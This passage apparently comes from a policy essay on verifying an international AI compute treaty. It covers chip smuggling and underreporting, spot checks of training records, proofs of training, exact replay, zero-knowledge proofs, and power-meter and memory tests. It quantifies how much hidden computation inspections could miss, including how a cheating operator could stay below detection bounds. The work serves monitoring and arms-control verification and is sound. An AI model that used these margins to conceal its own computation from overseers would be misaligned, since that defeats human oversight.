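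### When the cheat controls the factory

All of this assumes that the factory reports its output honestly. China makes its own AI chips, mainly Huawei's, and its government could take chips for a secret cluster from the production line before anyone counted them. Those chips would not cross a border or require a foreign payment. The United States could do something similar as more of its chips come from domestic factories.

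China's AI chip output is still small. In a Hudson Institute text, David Feith cites an estimate that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips in 2026, compared with 6.89 million for the United States. A B300 does roughly the work of two and a half H100s, so Huawei's output that year would equal 155,000 to 400,000 H100s. If the state hid a tenth of those chips, they could pass the pact's limit in one to three weeks.

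To catch a factory that underreports its output, inspectors would have to estimate how many chips it could have made and compare that with the number it reported. Wasil and colleagues suggest estimating capacity from floor space and the number of lithography machines. Such an estimate might expose a factory that reported only half its output, but one that left out a tenth could attribute the difference to faulty chips or idle machines. Continuous monitoring inside the plant would make smaller omissions easier to detect, if the state allowed it.

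Koopmanschap and Barten are more confident about new production than about hidden buildings. They think nobody could secretly build a factory for frontier chips today, and that in the worst case the parties could halt production altogether. But they don't explain how the United States and China would confirm that the other enforces the rules at home. That is the difficult part between rivals, and a declared factory that reports false output figures is a more realistic danger than a secret one.

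### Can a chip report where it is?

A chip with a secret signing key can answer a message from a server whose position the inspector knows. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so an answer that returns within 10 milliseconds of the message being sent came from at most 1,000 kilometres away. Timing answers to several servers in different places narrows down the area. An operator can delay an answer but cannot make it travel faster than light, so the operator can make a chip appear further from a server than it is, but not nearer.

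The check places a chip only within a region. That may be enough to show that the chip has left the country, but not whether it is in a declared building or an undeclared one next door. Scher and Thiergart see an advantage in this imprecision, because a state may accept a check that doesn't reveal exact addresses. The scheme fails if someone extracts the key and answers from elsewhere. Most chips that predate the registry would also need new equipment to take part. A chip that stops answering may be hidden, broken or switched off, and an inspector would have to visit to find out which.

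### How small a hidden site would be enough?

The calculations so far used the example pact's limit, which is low by current standards. Wasil and colleagues put the largest training runs of 2024 at about 10^25 FLOP. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from a UN advisory board, puts the doubling time for training computation at about six months. At that rate, the largest runs would reach about 3 × 10^26 FLOP by late 2026. Public estimates for xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, are already near 5 × 10^26, so 10^27 is a reasonable round figure for a frontier run today. The table assumes, as before, that chips do useful work at 40 percent of their peak.

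| Hidden stock (H100-equivalents) | FLOP per year | Time to pass the pact's limit of 10^25 | Time to complete a run of 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 660,000 (median smuggling estimate) | 8 × 10^27 | 11 hours | 6 weeks |
| 100,000 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 3 days | 9 to 10 months |
| 10,000 | 1.3 × 10^26 | 4 weeks | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 9 to 10 months | 80 years |

The smuggled chips in the first row went to many buyers, and no single operator is known to control them all, so the row overstates what one operator has obtained through smuggling.

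People who expect inspectors to find hidden sites are mostly thinking of the upper rows of the table. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much power as a small city and gives off distinctive heat. The UN brief likewise calls computing detectable because it takes up so much physical space. This seems right for a rival that wants to match the frontier within a year, which needs around 100,000 H100-equivalents. Even a very careful state would struggle to build and run such a site unnoticed.

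Koopmanschap and Barten expect better algorithms to keep reducing the computing needed to train a dangerous model. They argue that as this amount shrinks, finding hidden sites will be the first part of enforcement to fail. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* goes further, arguing that a developer might need only a small undeclared share of its computing to keep training. If the computing needed fell by a factor of three each year, which is within the range of published estimates, a model that takes 10^27 FLOP today would take 10^25 in a little over four years. A site with 1,000 H100s, which from above would look like any other air-conditioned building, could then train it in under a year.

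By then the most advanced models would be more capable, unless the pact had stopped their development. A pact meant to keep either side from gaining a decisive lead could therefore tolerate a few hidden sites of 1,000 chips, because their models would be several years behind. Those same sites could defeat a pact meant to ensure that nobody builds a model able to help design a biological weapon, since such a model would be just as dangerous four years late. The draft treaty has this second kind of aim and would monitor any cluster above 16 H100s. Satellites couldn't detect clusters that small, so enforcement would depend almost entirely on counting chips, including the millions that already exist.

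## Can false records of a computation pass a spot check?

Even if the operator declares every chip, its records of what the chips computed may be false, which is the concern of claim 1A. An inspector could test the records by repeating every job, but then she would need as many chips as the operator. In most designs, she therefore repeats only a small random sample of the jobs.

### Commit, challenge and re-execute

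A spot check has five steps:

1. The operator records each job as it runs: the code, the input data, the model's weights at the start and the result.
2. At agreed times, perhaps every day, it sends the inspector a commitment to all the new records.
3. The inspector chooses some records at random and tells the operator which ones.
4. The operator opens those records, and the inspector confirms that they match the commitment.
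5. She re-executes the recorded jobs and compares her results with the recorded ones.

An operator can commit to millions of records with a single short hash by building a Merkle tree. It hashes each record, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains. To open one record out of a million, the operator supplies the record and 20 other hashes, which are enough for the inspector to recompute the final hash. Because the opened records contain trade secrets, designers would have them opened and checked in a secure room that hides their contents from the inspector.

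The operator has to commit to its records before the inspector chooses which ones to check. If it knew in advance which 3,000 of its ten million jobs she would pick, it would need true records for only those jobs, or 0.03 percent, and could invent the rest. Once it has committed, it can't change the records, and any false one may be among those she picks. Her choice also has to be unpredictable, or the operator could work out in advance which records had to be true. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for checking training that a customer has bought from a cloud company, lists both conditions among its security assumptions.

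The method is older than modern AI. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces it to spot checks on remote computers that might have skipped their assigned work. Volunteer computing projects later mixed in tasks with known answers, which reduced the error rate with little overhead.

Because an operator can also commit to a false record, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes taking part of the record-keeping away from the operator. Network taps would hash everything that enters or leaves the data centre, so the operator would later have to produce data that match the actual traffic. The paper leaves open how the inspector would replay the computations exactly.

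### How many checks are enough?

Suppose that a share p of the records is false. One randomly chosen record is true with probability 1 − p, and k independently chosen records are all true with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of catching at least one false record is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

If 1 percent of the records are false, 300 checks catch at least one with probability 1 − 0.99^300, or 95 percent. The total number of records doesn't appear in the formula, so 300 checks work as well on ten million records as on ten thousand. If only 0.1 percent are false, 300 checks have a 26 percent chance of catching one. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks would raise that chance to 96 percent.

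An inspector who finds nothing wrong can use the formula in reverse. If n checks all come back clean, the largest false share that she can't exclude at 95 percent confidence satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. So the bound is

p ≈ 3/n

An operator with a larger share of false records than this would fail the audit at least 95 times in 100. The probability that an operator who passes is honest also depends on what the inspector believed before the audit, so it isn't necessarily 95 percent.

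How much assurance a clean audit gives depends on the size of the fleet. An operator with 200,000 chips as fast as the H100, running at 40 percent of their peak as before, performs about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP in a year. The example pact's limit of 10^25 FLOP is 0.4 percent of that.

| Clean checks in a year | False share she can exclude | The same share in chips | FLOP those chips perform in a year | Chance of catching a violation of 10^25 FLOP |
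|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | above 1% | 2,000 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 70% |
| 3,000 | above 0.1% | 200 | 2.5 × 10^24 | over 99.99% |
| 10,000 | above 0.03% | 60 | 7.5 × 10^23 | close to 100% |

With 3,000 checks, the inspector can comfortably rule out a violation, because the 200 chips that might still be doing something else would need four years to reach the limit. With 300 checks, she could miss a share of false records large enough to hide a run of two and a half times the limit.

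The number of checks needed grows with the fleet. The pact limits the total amount of computation, so a violation of a given size is a smaller share of a larger fleet's work and takes more checks to detect. On 200,000 chips, an inspector can rule out a violation with 95 percent confidence after about 750 clean checks. On a million chips, she needs about 3,800. Both numbers double if she also applies the safety margin that Baker and colleagues propose and looks for violations of half the limit.

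A careful cheat would stay far below these bounds. To have a 90 percent chance of escaping detection in 3,000 checks, the operator could falsify the records of about seven chips out of 200,000.

Sampling also takes little computation. If each record covers one chip for one hour, 10,000 checks repeat only 10,000 of the 1.75 billion chip-hours, which a single chip could do in 14 months. In practice a large model doesn't fit on one chip, so the inspector would need a small cluster. She would also have to pick chip-hours at random rather than files, because otherwise a false record of a huge job would be no more likely to be checked than a true record of a tiny one.

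### What the formula takes for granted

All these figures assume that the records list every job and that each job needed all the chip time recorded for it. The inspector can't draw a job that isn't on the list. Replaying a job doesn't confirm its recorded time, because the result will still match if the operator finishes a genuine job in six hours and writes down ten. Claim 2A covers whether declared machines had time left over.

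The other premise is that a check always detects a false record. If it detects only half of them, p in the formula becomes p/2 and the inspector needs twice as many checks. That is feasible, but as with the monthly checks earlier, repetition doesn't help against a trick that always works. Baker and colleagues list testing for code and data designed to fool partial re-execution as an open research problem. Most research on training records addresses this premise.

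### Logged weights and sampled chips

Training produces intermediate weights that an inspector can compare, and *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) designs a scheme around them. At random moments, firmware on each chip briefly stops the work, hashes the weights in the chip's memory and stores the hash where the operator can't alter it. In the paper's example, this happens about once every ten days per chip. The operator keeps the weights that were hashed and a transcript of the training run, containing the settings, the data in the order of use and full copies of the weights saved during training.

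Inspectors then select chips at random, confirm their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and collect the hashes. For each hash, the operator must supply the transcript of a training run that produced the hashed weights. One chip holds only a slice of a large model, but that slice contains millions of numbers that depend on the run's whole history, so an unrelated run is extremely unlikely to produce the same ones. Inspectors test a transcript by retraining from one saved copy of the weights and checking that the result is close to the next saved copy.

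A single snapshot from a forbidden run is enough to expose it, so she has to visit only enough chips to find one. Suppose that the operator owns C chips which each perform a FLOP per day, and that the forbidden run takes H FLOP spread over T days. At least H/(aT) chips must take part. If each chip logs f snapshots a day on average and inspectors come every T days, a participating chip has logged at least one with probability 1 − e^(−fT). A randomly chosen chip is therefore incriminating with probability

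q = H/(aTC) × (1 − e^(−fT))

The chance of finding at least one such chip in s visits is 1 − (1 − q)^s, the same formula as for records. The operator gains little by stretching the run over several inspection periods, because although it can then use fewer chips, each faces more rounds of inspection.

Assuming a run of about 10^25 FLOP, monthly inspections and a 90 percent chance of detection, Shavit calculates that inspectors would have to check about 770 chips a year at an operator with 100,000 H100s, or 77,000 at one with ten million. By the same arithmetic, the roughly 20 million existing H100-equivalents would require about 154,000 checks a year. He assumes that one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, so this would take about 150 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

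Shavit points out, however, that a snapshot from the first 10^25 FLOP of a run looks the same as one from a permitted run that stopped there. The visits therefore guarantee detection only for runs of at least twice that size, and an inspector who wants to enforce the limit itself has to make twice as many visits.

Two other limits are harder to remove. The guarantee covers only the chips that the operator allows the inspector to monitor, and some chips would have to be exempt because Shavit knew of no straightforward way for firmware to tell training apart from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. The scheme also needs a reliable test for false transcripts, which Shavit did not have.

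### Proofs of learning and of training data

Shavit's idea of retraining selected segments comes from proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues introduced in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). They wanted to settle disputes over who owns a model, and to let a developer who spreads training over other people's computers check that those computers did the work. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) reports that later attacks showed some of these proofs can be forged with less computation than honest training requires.

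An arms control inspector needs stronger proof than a court settling an ownership dispute does. A thief has no reason to forge a proof of training if the forgery costs more than training his own model. But a state hiding a forbidden run might be willing to spend twice the cost of training on a forgery, which it could base on the true transcript. Shavit defines this harder problem as proof-of-training-transcript and leaves it to future research.

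He suggests ways to narrow the operator's options. The rules could require every run to start from weights that a known formula generates from a short seed, so that the inspector can confirm that nobody chose them by hand. The operator could also commit to its data and settings before training starts, when it can't yet know which weights the chips will log. Committing in advance works less well for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, because much of the data doesn't exist before training.

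Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, found that a model predicts a piece of text unusually well right after training on it, and that this advantage then fades. An inspector can use this effect to test a training transcript with little compute. For each saved copy of the weights, the inspector compares how well the model predicts the text it supposedly just trained on with how well it predicts text it has never seen. If the transcript is true, the advantage should jump at that copy. The effect appeared in GPT-2 and in the Pythia family of small language models, and it was clearer in the larger Pythia model.

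The same measurement puts an upper limit on how much of the declared data the operator left out. Suppose the inspector sets a threshold that 10 percent of the unseen texts fall below. If the model trained on all the declared texts, few of them should fall below it. Skipped texts behave like unseen ones, so about 10 percent of them should fall below it. If 2 percent of all the declared texts do, the operator skipped at most about a fifth of them.

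These tests added as little as 1.3 percent to the compute needed for training, and in the experiments they caught every known attack from the proof-of-learning literature. Choi and colleagues nevertheless call them heuristics and don't claim to have proved them secure. They also accept that a test that uses little compute will almost certainly miss a change to a few pieces of data. This hardly matters for a limit on FLOP, but it would matter a great deal if the pact banned a small set of dangerous biological sequences from the training data.

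By 2026 researchers were building such checks into complete systems, mostly for customers who pay a cloud company to adapt a model. Jin and colleagues' system divides training into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model for a few steps. The provider hashes the numbers that pass from one block to the next. The customer later chooses blocks at random, and a protected area of a processor recomputes them. Each block is small enough to fit there, and because neighbouring blocks must agree at their boundaries, the local checks together cover the whole run. Smaller blocks also make detection more likely for the same amount of recomputation, since the customer can sample more of them independently. The design assumes that the protected processor is sound, which a rival state would have good reason to question.

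### Why honest replays disagree

Re-execution is complicated because the same computation often gives different numbers on AI chips, which round after every operation and don't always perform the operations in the same order. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and adding 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

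An AI chip adds thousands of products to calculate each number, and it divides this work among many units that run in parallel. How it divides the work depends partly on the batch size, the number of requests it is handling together, which changes from moment to moment with customer demand. *DiFR* (2025) describes a further complication in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to only some of their parts. Other customers' requests in the same batch can affect which parts a token reaches.

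The differences are tiny, and most leave the output unchanged. *MarginGate* (2026) found that changes in batch size rarely alter the next token, doing so when two candidates are almost tied. But one changed token alters everything the model writes after it. In training, the differences carry over from step to step, and two honest runs slowly diverge.

An inspector can respond by accepting small differences or by making the replay exact.

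### What a tolerance lets through

A tolerance must be wide enough for honest operators to pass. Su and colleagues set theirs by carrying out the declared training on several kinds of chip before the real run and measuring the differences in the gradients, which are the adjustments that training makes to the weights. They compare the whole distribution of differences instead of the average, because a change confined to a few weights would barely move the average. After the provider has committed to its results, a committee replays randomly chosen stretches of the training and rejects any whose gradients fall outside the limits.

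None of the attacks that Su and colleagues tried passed their checks. Some were shortcuts, such as skipping part of each batch or using cruder arithmetic, which would free chip time for other work. In the hardest test, the attacker knew the limits and tried to stay within them. Two other methods, proof-of-learning and proof-of-training-data, each failed that test in at least one setting. The checks added a computing overhead of 14.3 percent, not counting the trial runs. The results don't carry over to a treaty unchanged, because the system relies on the provider losing a deposit if it fails a check and on most of the committee being honest. The system is also meant to catch only deviations that shift the gradients beyond the limits.

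The system also wrongly rejected some honest work, though less than 0.5 percent of it when the training setup was unchanged. When the limits were reused with other data or chips, the false alarm rate averaged 0.055 percent and reached 1.1 percent in the worst case. If each of 3,000 checks had even the average chance of a false alarm, an honest operator would pass all of them only about one time in five. The 3/n rule applies only when every check passes, so the inspector would have to loosen the tolerance or investigate alarms that are usually false.

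Loosening the tolerance gives a dishonest operator more room to cheat. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026) studied companies that promise to add random noise during training to protect personal data. They showed that any allowance for honest disagreement can also hide manipulations too small for a single check to flag. Their remedy is for the checker to add up the differences it has tolerated and stop accepting them once the total exceeds a budget, so the operator can't take the full allowance at every step. On language models, this took between 4.4 and 14.9 percent of the training time.

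Tolerance is a smaller problem for the example pact than for Ge and colleagues. An operator that slightly alters the weights within the tolerance has still done nearly all the declared work and has few chip-hours left for a forbidden run. The tolerance matters more when a model answers requests, because an operator could send a hidden message by choosing between two acceptable tokens.

### Making the replay exact

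If the inspector knows the order in which the operator's chips added their numbers, she can add them in the same order and get exactly the same result. Most of what determines the order stays fixed while a model is in service, so the operator can record it once: the type of chip, the software version and the way the model is spread over the chips. The batch size changes constantly, but it is a single whole number and adds almost nothing to the log. For mixture-of-experts models, the operator may have to keep the whole batch. The inspector doesn't need the same type of chip, as long as hers can reproduce the order of the additions.

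The records have to cover the software that schedules requests and reuses earlier results, as well as the arithmetic. *Vosti* (2026) points out that this software also decides which numbers reach the chip. A replay that does the additions in the right order will still give the wrong result if the software supplies different numbers.

Operators can also choose software that always gives the same answer. *DiFR* notes that if the software fixes the order of additions whatever the batch size, the inspector can rerun the model once and require an exact match, provided that the hardware and software stay the same. *LLM-42* (2026) proposes letting the chips work at normal speed and then recomputing the latest tokens in groups of a fixed size before the user receives them. *MarginGate* recomputes only the near-ties, which made up 19 percent of the steps on one model and 15 percent on another, but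 it covers only models that always choose the most likely token.

Exact replay of training is harder. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), the trainer calculates with more digits than it needs, rounds the results and logs which way it rounded borderline cases. An auditor with different hardware uses the log to round them the same way, so errors can't build up from one step to the next. Su and colleagues found that deterministic replay added nearly five times as much computing overhead as their tolerance-based method, and more than a thousand times as much stored evidence.

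For inference, exact replay looks like the better choice, since the extra records are small and any mismatch must then be a fault or a false record. Inspectors of training will probably have to accept some mismatch for now.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would let the inspector check a record without repeating the computation or seeing the model. The operator commits to its weights, then proves that a model with those weights produces a given output from a given input. To do this, it writes the whole computation as a table of whole numbers linked by fixed rules. The table in *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) has about 600 billion entries for one text of 16,384 tokens and a model with 32 billion weights. The operator commits to an encoded version of the table, in which one wrong entry changes the encoding almost everywhere, and then answers questions about random points. A hash of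 the commitment can supply the random choices, so the operator can produce the proof without interacting with the inspector.

The commitment again comes before the challenge, but a proof catches far more than a spot check of the table would. Checking a few thousand randomly chosen entries would almost certainly miss a single false number among 600 billion. Solberg calculates an error bound of 2^−103 for his system, or about one in 10^31.

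These proofs used to be very slow. zkLLM, a system from 2024, needed about 803 seconds on one processor for a single proof about a model with 13 billion weights, or about 108 proofs a day. Even that speed is useful for sampling, because a hundred such processors, 0.05 percent of the 200,000-chip fleet, could produce about 10,800 proofs a day. If all of them were valid, the inspector could rule out a false share above 0.028 percent for that day's inference.

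Proofs now take much less time and money. Solberg's system proves a 4,096-token computation by a model with 32 billion weights in 92.5 seconds on one processor, for about six cents. One processor could finish 3,000 such proofs in just over three days. Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from the AI company Anthropic, which handles about 111 tokens per second on one H100 for a model with 400 billion weights. At that rate, 10,000 proofs, each covering 1,024 tokens, would take roughly a day. By default, each proof confirms only the one token that follows those 1,024.

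Producing a proof with Solberg's system still takes 41 to 50 times as long as the computation, so operators could prove only a sample of their work. Each proof also reveals a little about the model, so the proofs aren't zero-knowledge yet. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal secret weights. FlashProve does hide the weights.

The operator would also have to run a version of its model that uses only whole numbers, because a proof about that version does not verify a computation done in ordinary rounded arithmetic. On one test, Solberg's whole-number version chose the same most likely token as the original at 86 percent of positions. For two other models, the whole-number versions scored within two percentage points of the originals on two standard exams. An agreement that relied on these proofs would have to require operators to serve the whole-number version to their customers,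 and some would object to the loss of quality.

An inspector also needs to know which chips did the work, how long they took, and whether anything else ran. A valid proof doesn't show any of these, and re-execution can't rule out other computations either.

Proving an entire training run is still far from practical. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, cite a system, Kaizen, that takes about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an old image-recognition model. A large run has many thousands of steps. Ge and colleagues report that even for a model with only 10 million weights, proving can take more than 1,000 times the resources of training.

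Liang and colleagues therefore have the trainer prove how well the finished model performs instead. The trainer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test questions, so it can't tune the model to them. It then proves the model's score. For a model with 13 billion weights, the parts of the computation that they measured took 131 seconds to prove, regardless of how long training had lasted. Such a proof could help with claim 1B, for instance by showing, without revealing the weights, that a declared model passes a safety test. It can't enforce a limit on FLOP, because a test score doesn't establish how much computing went into the model.

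## How much undeclared work can run on declared machines?

An operator can pass every spot check of its records and still train a forbidden model on the same chips, because replaying a job doesn't show whether it originally took less time than recorded. Claim 2A, that the declared clusters do no other large-scale work, depends on how much time and capacity the true jobs leave free.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

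Scher and Thiergart call the argument that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation "compute accounting". They would let the operator combine methods to support it. For example, inspectors might rerun parts of some jobs and classify others from chip measurements or features of the code. Cankaya and colleagues likewise argue that once inspectors have confirmed enough of the traffic recorded by their network taps, the cluster would not have had the time or free machines for hidden jobs.

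The argument works only if the inspector can convert jobs into hours. Baker and colleagues suggest counting chip-hours with an electricity meter on the unit that powers each server, backed by tamper-evident packaging and cameras. To work out how many chip-hours the declared jobs needed, the inspector must also assume how efficiently the chips ran. An operator with 100,000 chips as fast as the H100 might declare jobs that would fill the year at 40 percent of the chips' peak speed. If better software raises that to 50 percent, the operator finishes in 80 percent of the year and can use the rest to perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, thirty times the pact's limit.

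The inspector could instead assume an efficiency so high that no operator can beat it, but Baker and colleagues warn that honest operators might then be unable to account for their own chips. If she assumes 50 percent and an honest operator manages 40, a fifth of its chip-hours will be unexplained. Recognising jobs by a physical signature, such as a pattern of power use, may not solve the problem either, because an operator might be able to run a job in fewer chip-hours without changing its signature.

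Some training work also leaves no trace in the result. To save memory, chips often discard intermediate results and calculate them again later. Scher and Thiergart point out that the chips then perform more operations than the job requires, and that an operator could exploit the difference. Repeating the whole first pass through the model adds two FLOP per weight per token to the usual six. An operator that claims to repeat these calculations but doesn't frees a quarter of the recorded operations for other work.

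*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes secure processors that issue receipts for what each AI chip did. It mentions as an open problem that extra computing could enter through inputs that are supposedly training data. If an undeclared job produced those data, a correct account of the declared job would leave out part of the computing behind the model.

### One power reading, many explanations

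Every operation uses energy, and a meter on the power cable doesn't depend on the operator's chips or software. Kimpson and colleagues therefore asked how much hidden computation a power reading can exclude when the operator is trying to deceive the inspector. They start from a simple model of a chip's power draw:

P = r × F + P₀

P is the power in watts, F is the number of operations per second, and r is the energy per operation. P₀ is the overhead, which includes leakage current, cooling and whatever else the machine draws when it isn't calculating. The meter measures only P, while the operator controls or influences P₀, r and F.

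The energy used per operation varies widely. A transistor uses energy mainly when it switches, so multiplying zeros takes less energy than multiplying numbers whose bits keep changing. Shorter number formats use less energy than longer ones, and fetching data from distant memory uses more than working with data already on the chip. Higher voltage also increases the energy per operation. Clock speed has no direct effect, but a faster clock usually comes with a higher voltage.

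Kimpson and colleagues measured these effects on an Nvidia A100, the generation before the H100. They ran the same matrix multiplication in 60 combinations of number format, memory location and type of data. Energy use ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, a 25-fold difference. The number format accounted for a factor of 13.5, the data values for 1.88 and the memory location for only 1.04. They couldn't vary the voltage, so they took a factor of about 1.5 for it from the physics of such chips.

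If the inspector can confirm that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, the range narrows to between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation, which is still a factor of two. Ignoring overhead, a reading of 220 watts could mean 100 trillion operations per second at the high end of that range or 200 trillion at the low end.

### How much can the meter not exclude?

Kimpson and colleagues express the answer as β, an upper limit on the hidden computation that the meter can't exclude. They measure both β and the declared work, h, as shares of the machine's capacity, which is the number of operations it could perform in the declared number format if it ran at its published peak speed the whole time.

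Two things limit the hidden work. The first is energy. The inspector must accept any total that honest declared work could have used. If that work in fact used less than the maximum, the difference could have powered something else, and uncertainty about the overhead provides more room of the same kind. The second is capacity, because hidden work has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. The smaller limit applies:

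β(h) = min[s h + b, (1 − h) γ]

The other three symbols are fixed for a given chip and set of assumptions:

- **s** is the uncertainty in the energy cost of a declared operation, divided by the lowest cost of a hidden one. On the A100 it is (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51, or about 2.14.
- **b** is the uncertainty in the overhead, divided by the power that hidden operations would draw at the declared format's peak rate. Here it is 41.2 watts divided by 159 watts, or about 0.26.
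- **γ** is the peak speed of the hidden work's number format, divided by that of the declared format. An A100 can do 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second and 312 trillion 16-bit ones, so γ is 2.

To find the overhead, Kimpson and colleagues measured the idle chip's power draw in several states. It drew 62.9 watts when cold and 96.2 watts just after heavy work, and allowing for 5 percent meter error widened the gap to 41.2 watts. To find the energy used by hidden work, they added varying amounts of it to a fixed declared job in a ten-second window and measured how much the total energy rose. Each extra 8-bit operation added 0.53 picojoules, which they lowered to 0.51 to allow for statistical error.

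| Declared work (h) | Energy limit | Capacity limit | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.26 | 2.00 | 0.26 |
| 20% | 0.69 | 1.60 | 0.69 |
| 42% | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 70% | 1.76 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 2.18 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 100% | 2.40 | 0 | 0 |

More declared work gives the operator more cover for hidden energy use but less free time. The worst case for the inspector is the point where the two limits meet. As long as b is smaller than γ, β there equals

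γ (s + b) / (s + γ) = 2 × 2.40 / 4.14 ≈ 1.16

and the declared work takes up (γ − b) / (s + γ), or about 42 percent of capacity.

β can exceed 1 because it counts hidden work in units of 16-bit capacity. Operations in 8-bit run twice as fast, so running them in the 58 percent of the time that remains gives 2 × 0.58 = 1.16. At full declared utilisation the energy limit would allow even more hidden work, but the machine has no time left, so β is zero.

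The worst case for inspectors is close to ordinary use. A well-run training job reaches about 40 percent of peak speed, the figure used in the examples above. Such a job may keep the chip occupied all day, but the formula assumes that the operator could have done the same work at peak speed and used the rest of the day for something else. Real programs can't quite reach peak speed, and when Kimpson and colleagues replaced the published peaks with the speeds their own programs reached, the worst case fell from 1.16 to 0.91.

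The formula also assumes that declared work, hidden work and overhead can all take the values that best suit the cheat, which may not be possible in a single run. So Kimpson and colleagues built schedules containing real hidden work and compared their energy use with that of honest ones. The meter test accepted hidden work worth 0.19, 0.29 and 0.41 of the machine's capacity, with declared work at 10, 15 and 21.6 percent respectively. The last schedule passed by less than 1 percent of the honest total. At that level of declared work, the formula allows 0.72. The true worst case for this chip is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16. Even 0.41 is far too much hidden work for an inspector to rely on only a meter and a way to check the number format.

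### What would bring the bound down?

Kimpson and colleagues then calculated how far the worst case falls as the inspector gains information or makes stronger assumptions about the cheat. Each row of the table keeps the conditions of the rows above it.

| Added condition | What it requires | Worst-case β |
|---|---|---|
| Declared number format checked | Proof that the declared work ran in that format | 1.16 |
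| Declared work rerun to measure its energy cost | Similar hardware, and knowledge of the operator's clock speed and memory use | 0.34 |
| Hidden work must be useful | Hidden work that costs at least as much energy as two measured examples | 0.071 |
| Overhead of a cold chip excluded | A chip that was working the whole time | 0.059 |

Rerunning the declared work tells the inspector how much energy it should have used, so the operator can no longer exploit the twofold range. But she also needs to know the clock speed the operator used, because clock speed is linked to voltage. Without it, β stays near 1. No method of observing the clock is ready for use. A chip could report its own clock speed, if she trusted it, or an antenna beside the rack might pick it up from the chip's magnetic field, though Kimpson and colleagues leave the antenna to future research.

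The value of 0.34 is also based on an assumed error of 0.05 picojoules per operation when her measurement is applied to the operator's hardware. Chips of the same model differed by no more than 2 to 3 percent, and an error of that size would give a β of 0.29 to 0.32. For chips from different makers, Kimpson and colleagues consider an error of 0.2 picojoules, which would raise β to about 0.54.

The third row has the largest effect and requires no new instrument. The hidden operations that use the least energy multiply zeros, which produces nothing useful. Kimpson and colleagues therefore measured part of a real language model processing real text in mostly 8-bit arithmetic, and found that two versions of the calculation used 2.54 and 3.21 picojoules per operation. If hidden work uses at least that much, the same spare energy supports only a fifth as many operations. They don't claim that all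 useful computing uses this much energy, and a state would have good reason to look for methods that use less, so 0.059 is not a measured limit on such a state.

If the cheating operator instead wants to train a model and needs 16-bit numbers to do it, hidden work uses more energy and loses its speed advantage. The worst case is then 0.66 with the format check alone, or 0.23 with rerunning as well. The need for 16-bit numbers may not last, since newer chips offer 8-bit formats that some developers already use in training.

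About 70 percent of the final β of 0.059 comes from uncertainty about the overhead. Measuring the overhead on site with a trusted instrument would reduce β to about 0.030.

For a large fleet, even small values of β matter. If the result for one chip scaled linearly to 200,000 A100s, a β of 0.059 would allow about 1.2 × 10^26 hidden operations a year. That is twelve times the example pact's limit, but too few for a frontier run of 10^27. Power meters may therefore be of some use for a pact with a high limit but little use for one with a low limit.

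Kimpson and colleagues haven't shown that their result scales to many machines, because an operator can choose how to spread its declared work across them. All their measurements come from one model of chip in one cluster. They read the energy from a counter inside the chip, which is acceptable in a laboratory but not in an inspection, and the chip's maker publishes no accuracy figure for it. An external meter would also record cooling and losses in power conversion, which would widen the uncertainty. They also assume that nobody has tampered with the meter and that the declared work really ran.

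However, they used only the total energy. Changes in power over time might reveal more, particularly about the type of work. But *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) found that a monitor of this kind can miss hidden training without warning if its reference data are incomplete.

The company Lucid Computing plans an 18-month trial in which one team builds verification equipment and another tries to defeat it. One target, set out in its *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, is an error of at most 10 percent against benchmarks that relate an H100's power to its computing. Meeting that target on known jobs would be weak evidence of accuracy on other jobs, because on the A100 the data values alone changed the energy per operation by almost a factor of two. The attacks will therefore be more informative than the tests on known jobs.

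### Leaving no room in memory

Hidden work also needs memory. Training a model with 100 billion weights commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, or 1.6 terabytes, which would fill the fast memory of a dozen Nvidia H200 chips. If an inspector could show that a machine had no free memory, she could rule out such a job without measuring energy use.

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes how an inspector might detect memory reserved for undeclared work. The inspector fills the machine's entire memory with random data, which no program can compress, then requests the contents of randomly chosen positions, setting a very short deadline for each answer. If the operator has kept some of the memory for other uses, the machine must fetch the missing data from elsewhere or recalculate them, which makes those answers late. Filling the memory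 also erases its previous contents, so the procedure serves as a verified wipe too.

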